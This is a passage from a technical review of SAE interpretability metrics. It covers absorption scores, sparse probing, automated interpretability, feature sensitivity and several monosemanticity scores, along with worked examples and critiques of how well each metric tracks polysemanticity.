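$$\frac{B}{B + M} .$$

The absorption score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench reports one minus this average so that higher is better, though papers often give the absorption score itself.

Suppose the main latents contribute 2, the absorbing latents contribute 3, and the activation's projection is 6. The main latents contribute less than the full projection, and the absorbing latents contribute half of it. The score is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

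The remaining 1 is missing from the reconstruction and doesn't affect the score. If the absorbing latents contributed nothing, the score would be 0, even though the SAE would have lost two thirds of the letter signal. The metric therefore measures how the SAE divides the signal it keeps, and reconstruction metrics are needed to measure the signal it loses.

This version handles partial absorption better than the ablation-based one. In the toy example where the specific latent supplied 0.78 of the general concept and the general latent supplied 0.22, its score would be about 0.78. The ablation-based metric would count no absorption, because the general latent was active.

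### Thresholds that exclude almost nothing

The published settings effectively disable all three thresholds in step 4. The minimum cosine similarity is −1, which every latent meets. The maximum number of absorbing latents equals the number of latents in the SAE, and the minimum share of the projection is 0. Any active latent with even a slight positive contribution therefore counts as absorbing.

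This can produce a substantial score without any absorption. Suppose the main latents contribute 5.9 of a projection of 6, and 40 unrelated latents are also active. Because decoder directions overlap slightly, 20 of these contribute +0.1 each and 20 contribute −0.1 each. Their total contribution is zero, but the metric counts only the positive ones, which add up to 2. The score is 2 / (2 + 5.9) = 0.25. If the main latents contributed 6.1 instead, the score would drop to 0, because they would account for the whole projection.

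Later versions of the SAEBench paper give the same settings, but the code may have used stricter ones. A results file on Hugging Face from an April 2025 run on a Matryoshka SAE at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B lists the 0.03 rule and the limit of ten main latents, but not the other three thresholds. Besides the average score, it gives a full-absorption rate, which counts tokens where the main latents are essentially inactive and another latent supplies a substantial part of the letter signal.

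For the letter P, the full-absorption rate is 24.6% but the average score is 0.214. With the published settings, every fully absorbed token should score about 1, so the average should be at least about 0.246. The code probably excluded some absorbing latents that the published settings would include. Researchers who apply the printed formula may therefore get scores that aren't comparable with SAEBench's.

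In the same file, the SAE's average score is 0.226, but scores for individual letters range from 0.003 for Q to 0.84 for O.

### How absorption relates to polysemanticity

Absorption makes the general latent miss some tokens that start with S. It still fires only on tokens that start with S, and its decoder direction can still match the concept exactly, so it isn't polysemantic in the usual sense. The specific latent, which fires on "short", gains "starts with S" as a second concept in its decoder direction. Because "short" always starts with S, someone who reads the texts that activate this latent sees only "short".

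The polysemanticity measure $P$ of Mencattini and colleagues counts only the specific latent as mixed, and in practice the mixture can be slight. Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, or about 0.014 when squared. If the probe's direction is close to the true concept, a "starts with S" component this small would barely change $P$, even though the latent determined the model's answer on "short".

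The 0.03 rule for splitting can also miss absorption. Suppose the main latent fires on 950 of 1,000 tokens that start with S and on nothing else, while 50 specific latents absorb one token each. The main latent's F1 is 0.974, and adding any one of the specific latents raises it by only about 0.0005, so the rule detects no split even though the main latent misses 5% of the tokens.

Absorption can also occur without hedging. Hedging mixes concepts because an SAE has too few latents, but the toy SAE that showed absorption had one latent for every concept. A hedged latent also usually has an impure direction, while the general latent in full absorption can keep a pure one.

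An absorption score provides little information about other kinds of mixing. A "starts with S" latent that also fires on Korean text can still supply the whole S signal on English words, giving a score near 0. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* leaves absorption out of its audit because the metric is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not to measure general quality.

### Do the two metrics agree beyond spelling?

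Nearly all the evidence on absorption comes from studying features for a token's first letter. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (Jakub Dvořák, August 2026) tests both kinds of metric on whether a token is capitalized, using Gemma Scope SAEs on two sizes of Gemma 2.

The projection-based metric gave an absorption rate of 0.12 on 130 tokens, compared with 0.03 for random directions. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.077 to 0.191 and 0.014 to 0.081, overlap slightly. The ablation-based metric detected no absorption in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B or in 273 on Gemma-2-9B.

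Dvořák checked two simple explanations for the zeros. Gemma-2-9B could do the task, identifying capitalized tokens with 91% accuracy. The ablation-based metric also worked at the layer he used, where it gave 0.045 for spelling. When he made the spelling task harder, lowering accuracy to about 90%, the metric still gave absorption values of 0.017 to 0.035.

He concludes that the projection-based metric appears to over-report absorption on capitalization. He suggests this is likely because the SAE spreads such a common concept over several latents, and one of them can have the largest projection without the model relying on it as a substitute.

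The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The ablation-based metric requires one latent to dominate, so it would also give zero if several latents had absorbed the concept together. The two metrics also disagree on spelling, the task they were designed for. As Dvořák varied spelling accuracy from 53% to 97%, the ablation-based rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030 while the projection-based rate stayed around 0.60. If the ratio between the two rates at 97% accuracy held for capitalization, a projection-based rate of 0.12 would correspond to an ablation-based rate of 0.006. At that rate, the chance of finding no absorption would be about 19% in 273 tokens but only about 1% in 727. The zeros therefore suggest that the two metrics disagree more on capitalization than on spelling, although the rate of 0.12 is uncertain.

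His projection-based metric also differs slightly from SAEBench's, because it tests for a single dominant latent, whereas SAEBench adds up contributions from many. The post is one researcher's work on one model family, and capitalization was the only non-spelling property with enough tokens for a useful test. The post gives a good reason to run both metrics on more concepts, but it is weak evidence about how wrong SAEBench's scores are. His finding that the ablation-based rate depends on task accuracy may matter more in practice, since two language models could get different rates partly because one spells better.

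### Three meanings of absorption

Part of the dispute is about what the word means. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, distinguish three notions:

| Notion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Structural | Whether the SAE represents a family of concepts by a shared general direction instead of a direction for each member |
| Per-sample firing | Whether a specific latent fires on an input that contains its concept |
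| Subset skipping | Whether a latent fires on all the cases of its concept or skips some |

Zhang and colleagues mainly study the structural notion of absorption, which is nearly the reverse of the original notion. If an SAE has a "fruit" latent that fires on every fruit and no latents for apples or pears, they would say the specific concepts are absorbed. Chanin and colleagues would find no absorption, because the general latent has no exceptions. Zhang and colleagues classify the earlier metric under subset skipping, which they describe as a specific latent skipping cases, but in the first-letter experiment the general latent skips them.

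Their theory predicts when a shared direction is the cheaper choice. Suppose an input contains $k$ members of a family, and each member's direction is the shared direction plus a distinct part of length $\alpha$. With a cost of $\lambda$ for each active latent, a separate latent for each member costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. A single shared latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when

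$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the loss is 1.2 with separate latents and 1.1 with a shared latent.

On synthetic data, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. That check computed the loss of the same two strategies, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Training real TopK SAEs on synthetic data was a better test, and the observed threshold was close to the predicted one in 12 of 16 settings.

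Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on a language model, Pythia-160M, using 50 families of nouns. They preregistered the prediction that families with a higher estimated threshold would show less absorption, with a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower. They measured absorption by how often the same latent was the most active one across a family's members. The correlation was initially +0.41, contradicting the prediction. They traced this to family size, since one latent is more likely to be the most active across a small family by chance. Correcting for chance brought the correlation close to zero, which removed the contrary result but did not support the theory.

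They then developed a new measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its members' directions. They chose a version for each of two layers, fixed the procedure, and tested it on families they had not yet scored. Controlling for family size, the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Random groups of nouns did not reproduce these correlations.

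The second test is evidence that decoder directions reflect families of concepts, because the researchers fixed the measure before scoring the new families. But they designed the test after the original prediction had failed, and it covers one small model. It also doesn't test either first-letter metric, since an SAE can have decoder directions for both a family and its members while its general latent still fails to activate in some cases where it should.

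### From letters to concept families

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extended the absorption test to ten families, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. Dalili and Mahdavi were studying feature splitting, which they attribute to concepts that need more than one direction. For example, activations for the months in Mistral-7B form a ring, which needs at least two dimensions.

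They prove that splitting is unavoidable if an SAE is limited to fewer active latents for such a concept than the concept has dimensions. For a circle and one active latent, the number of decoder directions required grows in proportion to 1/*error*, so halving the allowed error roughly doubles it. An L1 penalty encourages splitting even when enough latents can be active, because an extra latent can reduce the total activation. For example, two latents at right angles can reconstruct the point (1, 1) with activations that add up to 2, but an extra latent pointing along the diagonal can do it with an activation of 1.41.

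Their alternative, SASA, replaces single latents with groups that switch on together, so that one group can represent a whole ring. They compared it with three ordinary SAE designs on GPT-2 small, giving every SAE 24,576 decoder directions and the same training data. SASA used groups of six. The table shows absorption in percent, averaged over three training runs, with the best ordinary design for each test:

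| Test | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First letters, full absorption | 8.7 | 21.4 |
| Ten concept families, average absorption | 23.9 | 46.4 |

The two rows measure different units. In the first-letter test, Dalili and Mahdavi scored individual latents for every design, including SASA. In the family test, they scored a whole SASA group as one unit but still scored ordinary latents individually. If one direction in a group took over part of a concept from another direction in the same group, the family test would not count it.

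In another of their experiments, reducing the group size from six to two raised SASA's absorption on families from 23.9% to 43.4%, nearly the level of the best ordinary SAE. Average absorption on first letters rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Larger groups may represent families better, but they also leave more absorption uncounted, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The first-letter result is therefore the stronger evidence that SASA reduces absorption.

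SASA also reconstructed less accurately, recovering 98.7% of the language model's loss, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for the ordinary SAEs. In the family test, the ordinary designs had average absorption-like scores of 46% to 55%, so high scores are not limited to spelling. Without an ablation test on the same families, however, it isn't clear how much of this reflects latents that the model uses in place of the main ones.

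## Sparse probing, automated interpretability and direct monosemanticity scores

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a labelled concept, without any ablation. A latent predicts its concept poorly if it doesn't fire on some cases of that concept, or if it also fires on something else. The absorption tests already use sparse probing to pick a letter's main latents.

### Sparse probing

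In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues turn five labelled collections of text into 35 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics, and each has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the SAE on every text and average each latent's activation over the tokens.
2. Pick the $k$ latents whose mean activation differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it.
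3. Train a probe on those $k$ values alone and measure its accuracy on the test texts.

Karvonen and colleagues use $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on $k = 1$, because someone interpreting an SAE would like one latent per concept.

The selection rule, which compares each latent's mean activation between classes, can pick the wrong latent. Suppose one latent fires at 0.6 on every French text and never on other texts, while another averages 5.0 on French texts and 4.0 on the rest. At $k = 1$, the rule picks the second because its difference is larger (1.0 against 0.6), although the first would identify French perfectly.

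The next table shows how different faults affect accuracy. In this made-up test, half the texts are French, the other half are split evenly among German and three other languages, and each latent either fires at a fixed strength or not at all.

| How the SAE represents French | Accuracy, *k* = 1 | Accuracy, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for French only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One latent for French and computer code | 1.00 | 1.00 |
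| One latent for French and German, another for German only | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| One latent for four fifths of French texts, another for the rest | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Ten latents, each for a tenth of French texts | 0.55 | 0.75 |

At $k = 1$, a latent that mixes two concepts scores lower only if the second concept appears among the test texts. At $k = 5$, the probe can subtract a German latent from one that fires on both French and German, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that any single latent represents only one concept. Averaging over tokens also hides some misses, since a latent that skips half the words in every French text can still separate French from German.

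On Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on the same number of raw activation entries reached 0.65, and every SAE clearly beat it. But the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range across designs, widths and L0 values. The best results at $k = 1$ came from ReLU SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 above 200, although ReLU SAEs did worst on most other metrics.

### The larger version with 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, which are the basis of the sae-probes benchmark. They expected some to be hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. They read the latents at the last token only, pick the $k$ latents with the largest absolute difference in means between the two classes, and train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on its weights. For each dataset,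 they choose among ten penalty strengths by cross-validation. A single fixed penalty could disadvantage an SAE with small activations, because its probe needs larger weights.

They score probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* instead reports accuracies of 0.763 at $k = 1$ and 0.800 at $k = 5$ for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents, with very little variation between random seeds.

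Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with probing and found that they mostly didn't. When they added SAE probes to five standard methods and used validation data to select a method for each dataset, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. They also compared eight SAE designs released over about 14 months. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

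Their inspection of individual latents shows that a latent can have a high probing score while only loosely tracking the concept being probed. One latent distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Another identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78, though it seemed to respond to strings of numbers.

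Wrong labels, by contrast, can make a good latent look bad. One latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences scored only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled examples, the latent was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the model's activations.

A latent's score can also depend on which tokens express the concept in the test prompts. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't fire on the French translation. If the concept is meant to cover living rooms in any language, an English-only test would not reveal that the latent misses cases.

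### Automated interpretability

Sparse probing starts from a concept and looks for a latent. Automated interpretability starts from a latent and has a language model work out the concept, so it can cover latents for which nobody has labels. Karvonen and colleagues apply it to 1,000 latents per SAE, using GPT-4o mini in two phases:

1. In the generation phase, they collect the sequences that activate the latent most, plus others sampled with probability proportional to activation strength. They mark the tokens on which the latent fires, and the model writes a description.
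2. In the scoring phase, a model gets the description and 14 unmarked sequences in shuffled order: the two strongest examples, two sampled by strength and ten random ones. It predicts which of them activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of its predictions.

If none of the random sequences activates the latent, a model that always answers "no" gets 10 of 14 right, a score of 0.71, so the useful part of the scale runs only from about 0.71 to 1.

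A latent with two meanings can do well on this test. Suppose a latent fires on French text with a strength of 8 and on computer code with a strength of 2, and code accounts for 60% of the times it fires. The strongest examples are all French. Sampling by strength also favours French, which makes up

$$\frac{0.4 \times 8}{0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 2} = 73\%$$

of the sampled examples. If the description is "French text" and the second model applies it perfectly, the expected score is (10 + 2 + 2 × 0.73) / 14 = 0.96. In just over half of all test sets, no code appears and the score is 1, even though the latent responds to code more often than to French.

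If both meanings are strong, the first model's description may cover both, such as "French text or computer code". That description can also score 1, because the test measures whether someone can describe when a latent fires, and some mixtures are easy to describe.

The score barely changes when a latent fails to fire on examples of its concept, because the four activating sequences are chosen from those on which it does fire. If a latent fires on only a tenth of French texts, and 1% of random sequences are French, the model will wrongly answer "yes" about 0.1 times per test, which lowers the score by less than 0.01. Dividing a concept among many latents doesn't lower the score either, as long as each part can be described. Scores in SAEBench generally rose with width, as one would expect if narrower latents are easier to describe.

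Low scores can also be misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Karvonen and colleagues note that it has been difficult to find statistically significant differences between SAE designs with this kind of evaluation.

### Feature sensitivity

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (September 2025), Tian, Tian and Hu proposed a test for the missed cases. A latent's sensitivity is the share of new, suitable texts on which it fires. They judged suitability by the latent's own examples instead of a written description. When they added automated descriptions to the prompt, the generated texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

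To measure a latent's sensitivity, researchers collect 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly and five sampled by activation strength. GPT-4.1 mini writes ten new texts similar to these passages, and the researchers run the language model and SAE on the new texts. If the latent fires on seven of them, its sensitivity is 0.7.

The new texts might fail to activate a latent because they don't match its examples. To check this, people rated 102 texts against a latent's examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They judged only one of the 62 "unrelated". So the failures come mostly from the latents rather than from mismatched texts.

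On a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, most latents scored well on sensitivity, which correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated interpretability score. Tian and colleagues report that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since a latent whose true sensitivity is 0.7 has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or below on ten independent texts.

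Width has a clearer effect. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65k latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which tend to degrade less with width on other metrics. At a given width, SAEs with higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both patterns resemble those for absorption, which Tian and colleagues regard as one cause of poor sensitivity.

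These averages exclude 51% of latents at a width of 65k and 79% at a width of one million. Tian and colleagues dropped any latent that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, or that often stopped firing when they shortened its examples to about 20 tokens. The decline with width remained after they controlled for how often latents fire, but nobody knows how sensitive the excluded latents are.

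Sensitivity doesn't detect whether a latent mixes unrelated concepts. If a latent fires on French and on code, its examples include both, so the language model can write new texts of both kinds, and the latent fires on all of them. Sensitivity also doesn't detect when a concept is split across several narrow latents, because each latent is tested on text like its own examples.

### Words with several meanings

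The remaining scores are meant to measure monosemanticity itself. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word whose meaning depends on context. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in "the space between his teeth". For each pair, the test checks whether the same latent is most active on the word in both sentences. It should be the same latent when the meanings match and a different one when they don't.

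They report several summaries of the results:

- Accuracy is the share of pairs with the right outcome.
- Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent.
- Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents.
- Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent in which the meanings do match.
- F1 combines precision and recall.

Specificity isn't a sufficient measure by itself, since an SAE that fires at random has a specificity of almost exactly 1. F1 is also flawed, because an SAE whose top latent never changes still gets an F1 of 0.67, from a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

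That baseline puts the results for public SAEs in perspective:

| SAE trained on | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The Pythia and Gemma SAEs score close to chance on accuracy and below the trivial baseline on F1. Even for GPT-2, the figures imply that the top latent stayed the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings.

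I don't think this is strong evidence of polysemantic latents, though. A latent that fires on the word "space" in any sense represents a single word, yet it would fail every different-meaning pair. The result also depends on the language model. Specificity in GPT-2 rose only from around the sixth layer, which suggests that earlier layers don't yet distinguish between a word's senses, and an SAE can't separate meanings that the activation doesn't separate. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

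They checked whether the top latents represent meanings for three words, by looking at which tokens each latent's decoder direction makes the model more likely to predict. These tokens fit well for "space" in the astronaut sentence, where they include "flight" and "gravity", but not for "ball" in the sense of a dance, where they include "oons" and "istics".

Minegishi and colleagues also found that ReLU SAEs had a higher F1 than JumpReLU SAEs, which scored higher than TopK SAEs. They conclude that better sparsity and reconstruction don't guarantee better separation of meanings. A caption in their appendix lists JumpReLU first, which contradicts the main results. Their TopK SAEs also kept between 96 and 384 latents active, mostly far more than is usual, so the ranking may not hold for typical SAEs.

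### Similarity between activating images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, work with images. Their MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, where a pair counts for more if both images activate the latent strongly. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m},$$

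where $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings. The embeddings come from a separate image model, usually DINOv2. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A latent active on 1% of images could then score at most about 0.0001, but the published scores go up to 1.00, so the actual calculation presumably used the total weight.

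Suppose a latent fires at 1 on two photographs of parrots and at 0.5 on a photograph of a ruler. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photograph. The score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the latent fires on the ruler at only 0.1, the score rises to 0.77. A second meaning that activates the latent only weakly therefore has little effect on the score, as in automated interpretability.

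To validate the score, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 such comparisons, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and at least 93% when they differed by more than 0.8. This shows that the embeddings capture visual similarity roughly as people see it. It is weaker evidence that the score measures monosemanticity, because people were asked about similarity and did not see images that activated the units less strongly.

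Because the score is based on image similarity, it partly measures how narrow a latent is, not just whether it represents a single concept. A latent for "animal" fires on parrots, fish and horses, which look quite different, so it gets a low score even if it never fires on anything else. Pach and colleagues found this pattern in a Matryoshka SAE trained on photographs of species. The average score was 0.06 in the smallest subset, which tends to hold general concepts, and 0.24 among the latents added last.

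The monosemanticity score also depends heavily on the image encoder that supplies the embeddings. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the original neurons average 0.01 with embeddings from DINOv2 and 0.48 with embeddings from a smaller CLIP model. SAE latents scored higher than neurons with both encoders, but the absolute scores mean little unless the encoder is named.

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) added sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs and compared the MonoSemanticity score with a label-based measure, class purity, which is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. For SAEs on CLIP that keep 32 latents active, one of the penalties raised the average MonoSemanticity score from 0.50 to 0.53 and purity from 0.22 to 0.28. The two measures usually moved together for a given vision model.

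The MonoSemanticity score and purity can rank SAEs on different vision models in opposite orders. Without the penalty, the SAE on a third model, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, had a lower MonoSemanticity score than the SAE on CLIP (0.35 against 0.50) but a slightly higher purity (0.24 against 0.22). The MonoSemanticity score therefore seems safer for comparing SAEs on the same model than for comparing models.

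### The Tversky score

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) propose a score that needs no labels or outside encoder. They criticize the MonoSemanticity score because some encoders place all images in roughly the same direction. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 in DINOv3, and MonoSemanticity scores were also highest in CLIP and lowest in DINOv3.

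The Tversky score, published in July 2026, describes each image by the set of latents active on it. A latent counts as active if its activation exceeds its average in training. A latent's score is the average over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it. Each pair's score is the number of latents active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. If one image activates "wings", "beak" and "feathers" and another activates "wings", "beak" and "sky", they share two of four latents, so the pair scores 0.5. The idea is that images with one concept in common usually share some context too, whereas images that activate a mixed latent have little else in common.

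This metric in effect uses the SAE's own latents to evaluate the SAE. Suppose every latent mixes birds with cars: one fires on wings and wheels, another on beaks and headlights, and a third on feathers and bumpers. All three fire together on every bird and every car, so each gets a perfect score despite mixing the two.

The score also depends on how many latents are active. Every pair shares at least the latent being scored, so with ten latents active on each image, the lowest possible value is 1/19, or about 0.05, and with 64 it is 1/127, or about 0.01. That difference is large compared with the average score in one of their SAEs, which was 0.084, and it may partly explain why they found that TopK SAEs with ten active latents score highest.

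Filus and Pokuciński validated the Tversky score by comparing it with the MonoSemanticity score across latents. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for SAEs on DINOv3 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for those on CLIP. They also deleted the latents most important to a probe for an image class and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. Across 18 SAEs per image model, accuracy fell further for SAEs with higher average Tversky scores. With one latent deleted, the correlation between average score and accuracy drop on CLIP was 0.78 for the Tversky score and 0.72 for the MonoSemanticity score. The Tversky score had the lower correlation on DINOv3 (0.84 against 0.88) and on BLIP2 (0.72 against 0.82).

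The 18 SAEs had 10, 32 or 64 active latents, and this difference confounds the deletion test. When only ten are active, each probably carries more of the information, so deleting one does more damage. The Tversky score is also higher with fewer active latents, for the reason above. Comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active latents would have been a better test.

The table sets out which faults can lower each of the six scores.

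| Score | A latent mixes concepts | A latent misses cases | A concept is spread over many latents | Outside help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | If the test texts include the second concept | Yes, though averaging over tokens can hide it | Yes | Concept labels |
| Automated interpretability | If the description leaves out a meaning that is strong enough to be sampled | Hardly | No | A language model |
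| Feature sensitivity | No | Yes, if the misses are common | No | A language model |
| Words with several meanings | If it mixes two senses of one word | If another latent takes over as the most active | If the top latent changes between sentences | Word-sense labels |
| MonoSemanticity | If the meanings look different and both are strong | No | No | An image encoder |
| Tversky | Unless other latents mix the same concepts | No | No | None |

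## Testing the metrics against the predicted trade-off

Nobody can directly check whether a metric such as the isolation score follows $P$ on a language model, because computing $P$ requires known concepts. Mencattini and colleagues instead used their predicted trade-off as an indirect check. If increasing purity worsens rate or distortion, they reasoned, an SAE that beats another on both should be more polysemantic, and a metric that tracks polysemanticity should give it a worse score. They applied this test to nine scores from SAEBench, using the TopK and ReLU SAEs for Gemma that Karvonen and colleagues had trained and evaluated. None of the nine clearly passed, and automated interpretability did worst.

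### The violation rate and the rank correlation

Let $\hat P$ be a metric's score, turned round where necessary so that a higher value means more mixing. A pair of SAEs qualifies for the test if SAE $i$ has a rate and a distortion no higher than those of SAE $j$, and at least one of them is lower. The violation rate is

$$V = \frac{\text{number of qualifying pairs with } \hat P_i < \hat P_j}{\text{number of qualifying pairs}} .$$

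Mencattini and colleagues expect a faithful metric to have $V = 0$ and a random one to have $V = 0.5$. A value above 0.5 means the metric usually moves against the prediction.

Their second measure uses all the SAEs at once. It ranks them by rate and by distortion, adds the two ranks, and correlates the sum with the metric:

$$\rho = -\,\mathrm{corr}_{\text{Spearman}}\bigl(\mathrm{rank}(R_i) + \mathrm{rank}(D_i),\ \hat P_i\bigr).$$

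The minus sign makes +1 the ideal value, since mixing should fall as rate and distortion rise.

Here are three invented SAEs, with $\hat P$ equal to one minus the isolation score:

| SAE | Latents | Rate | Distortion | Isolation | $\hat P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65k | 40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 4k | 40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 4k | 80 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A forms a qualifying pair with both B and C. B and C don't form one with each other, because B has the lower rate but the higher distortion. A should look more mixed than both B and C. It looks more mixed than B but less mixed than C, so one of the two qualifying pairs is a violation and $V = 0.5$.

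For the correlation, A and B tie for the lowest rate, so each gets a rank of 1.5. The rank sums are 2.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 5 for C, while B has the lowest $\hat P$, followed by A and then C. The Spearman correlation is 0.5, so $\rho = -0.5$. The two measures differ here because $V$ excludes the comparison between B and C.

### Results for the nine metrics

| Metric | $V$, TopK | $V$, ReLU | $\rho$, TopK | $\rho$, ReLU |
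|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.351 | 0.709 | +0.19 | −0.30 |
| Splitting | 0.441 | 0.411 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Absorption | 0.480 | 0.766 | +0.18 | −0.23 |
| Isolation (RAVEL) | 0.520 | 0.778 | +0.11 | −0.39 |
| TPP | 0.525 | 0.862 | +0.13 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 0.614 | 0.855 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Disentanglement (RAVEL) | 0.733 | 0.857 | −0.00 | −0.49 |
| Unlearning | 0.762 | 0.788 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
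| Automated interpretability | 0.886 | 0.993 | −0.68 | −0.63 |

For TopK SAEs, Mencattini and colleagues report that automated interpretability and unlearning move against the prediction, that isolation, TPP and absorption are close to random, and that sparse probing and splitting agree weakly with it. Splitting, sparse probing and absorption all have $V$ below 0.5 and a positive correlation, but the caption of their table mistakenly lists only the first two. Absorption's correlation of +0.18 is almost the same as sparse probing's.

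On ReLU SAEs, eight of the nine violation rates are above 0.7 and every correlation is negative, so no metric passes on both measures. The paper reports results only for Gemma, although according to its introduction it would also cover GPT-2.

Splitting is the only metric with a low $V$ on ReLU, where its correlation is slightly negative. Ties may partly explain the low $V$, because $V$ counts a pair as a violation only if the scores are in the wrong order. A metric that gave every SAE the same score would have a perfect $V$ of 0. The splitting score is presumably based on the number of main latents the absorption test finds for each letter. These numbers are small, so two SAEs can easily tie.

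On TopK, RAVEL's disentanglement score, which averages cause and isolation, has a much higher $V$ than isolation alone (0.733 against 0.520). So in at least a fifth of the pairs, the SAE with the tighter limits had the higher cause score. Better reconstruction could explain this, since an edit is more likely to change the model's answer if the SAE preserves the relevant information.

Most of the TopK results are too close to chance to support a ranking. If the test had used 200 independent pairs, an unrelated metric would get a $V$ between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. TPP, isolation, absorption and splitting all fall in that range. The true range is wider, because the same SAE appears in many pairs. The positive correlations could also be due to chance, since with 50 SAEs an unrelated metric could get a correlation between about −0.28 and +0.28.

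### Why a perfect measure could fail

The larger problem is that the theorem doesn't justify the test. It implies that a metric's lowest $\hat P$ among all SAEs within given limits on rate and distortion can't rise when those limits loosen. The proof works for any number computed from an SAE, so all nine metrics satisfy this condition automatically.

$V$ compares individual SAEs instead of these minimum values, and the theorem makes no prediction about individual SAEs. The caption of the results table calls $V$ an "envelope-violation rate", which suggests a comparison of minimum values, but such a comparison could never produce a violation.

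The three-concept example from the discussion of the trade-off shows how the true $P$ can fail the test. The first two SAEs below come from that discussion, and the third is new. The third has one clean latent for $j$ and another that fires whenever $i$ or $k$ is present and always writes both, although $i$ and $k$ occur together on only 5% of inputs.

| SAE with two latents | Rate | Distortion | True $P$ |
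|---|---|---|---|
| Merges $i$ and $j$, keeps $k$ separate | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Monosemantic, for $j$ and $k$ | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Merges $i$ and $k$, keeps $j$ separate | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

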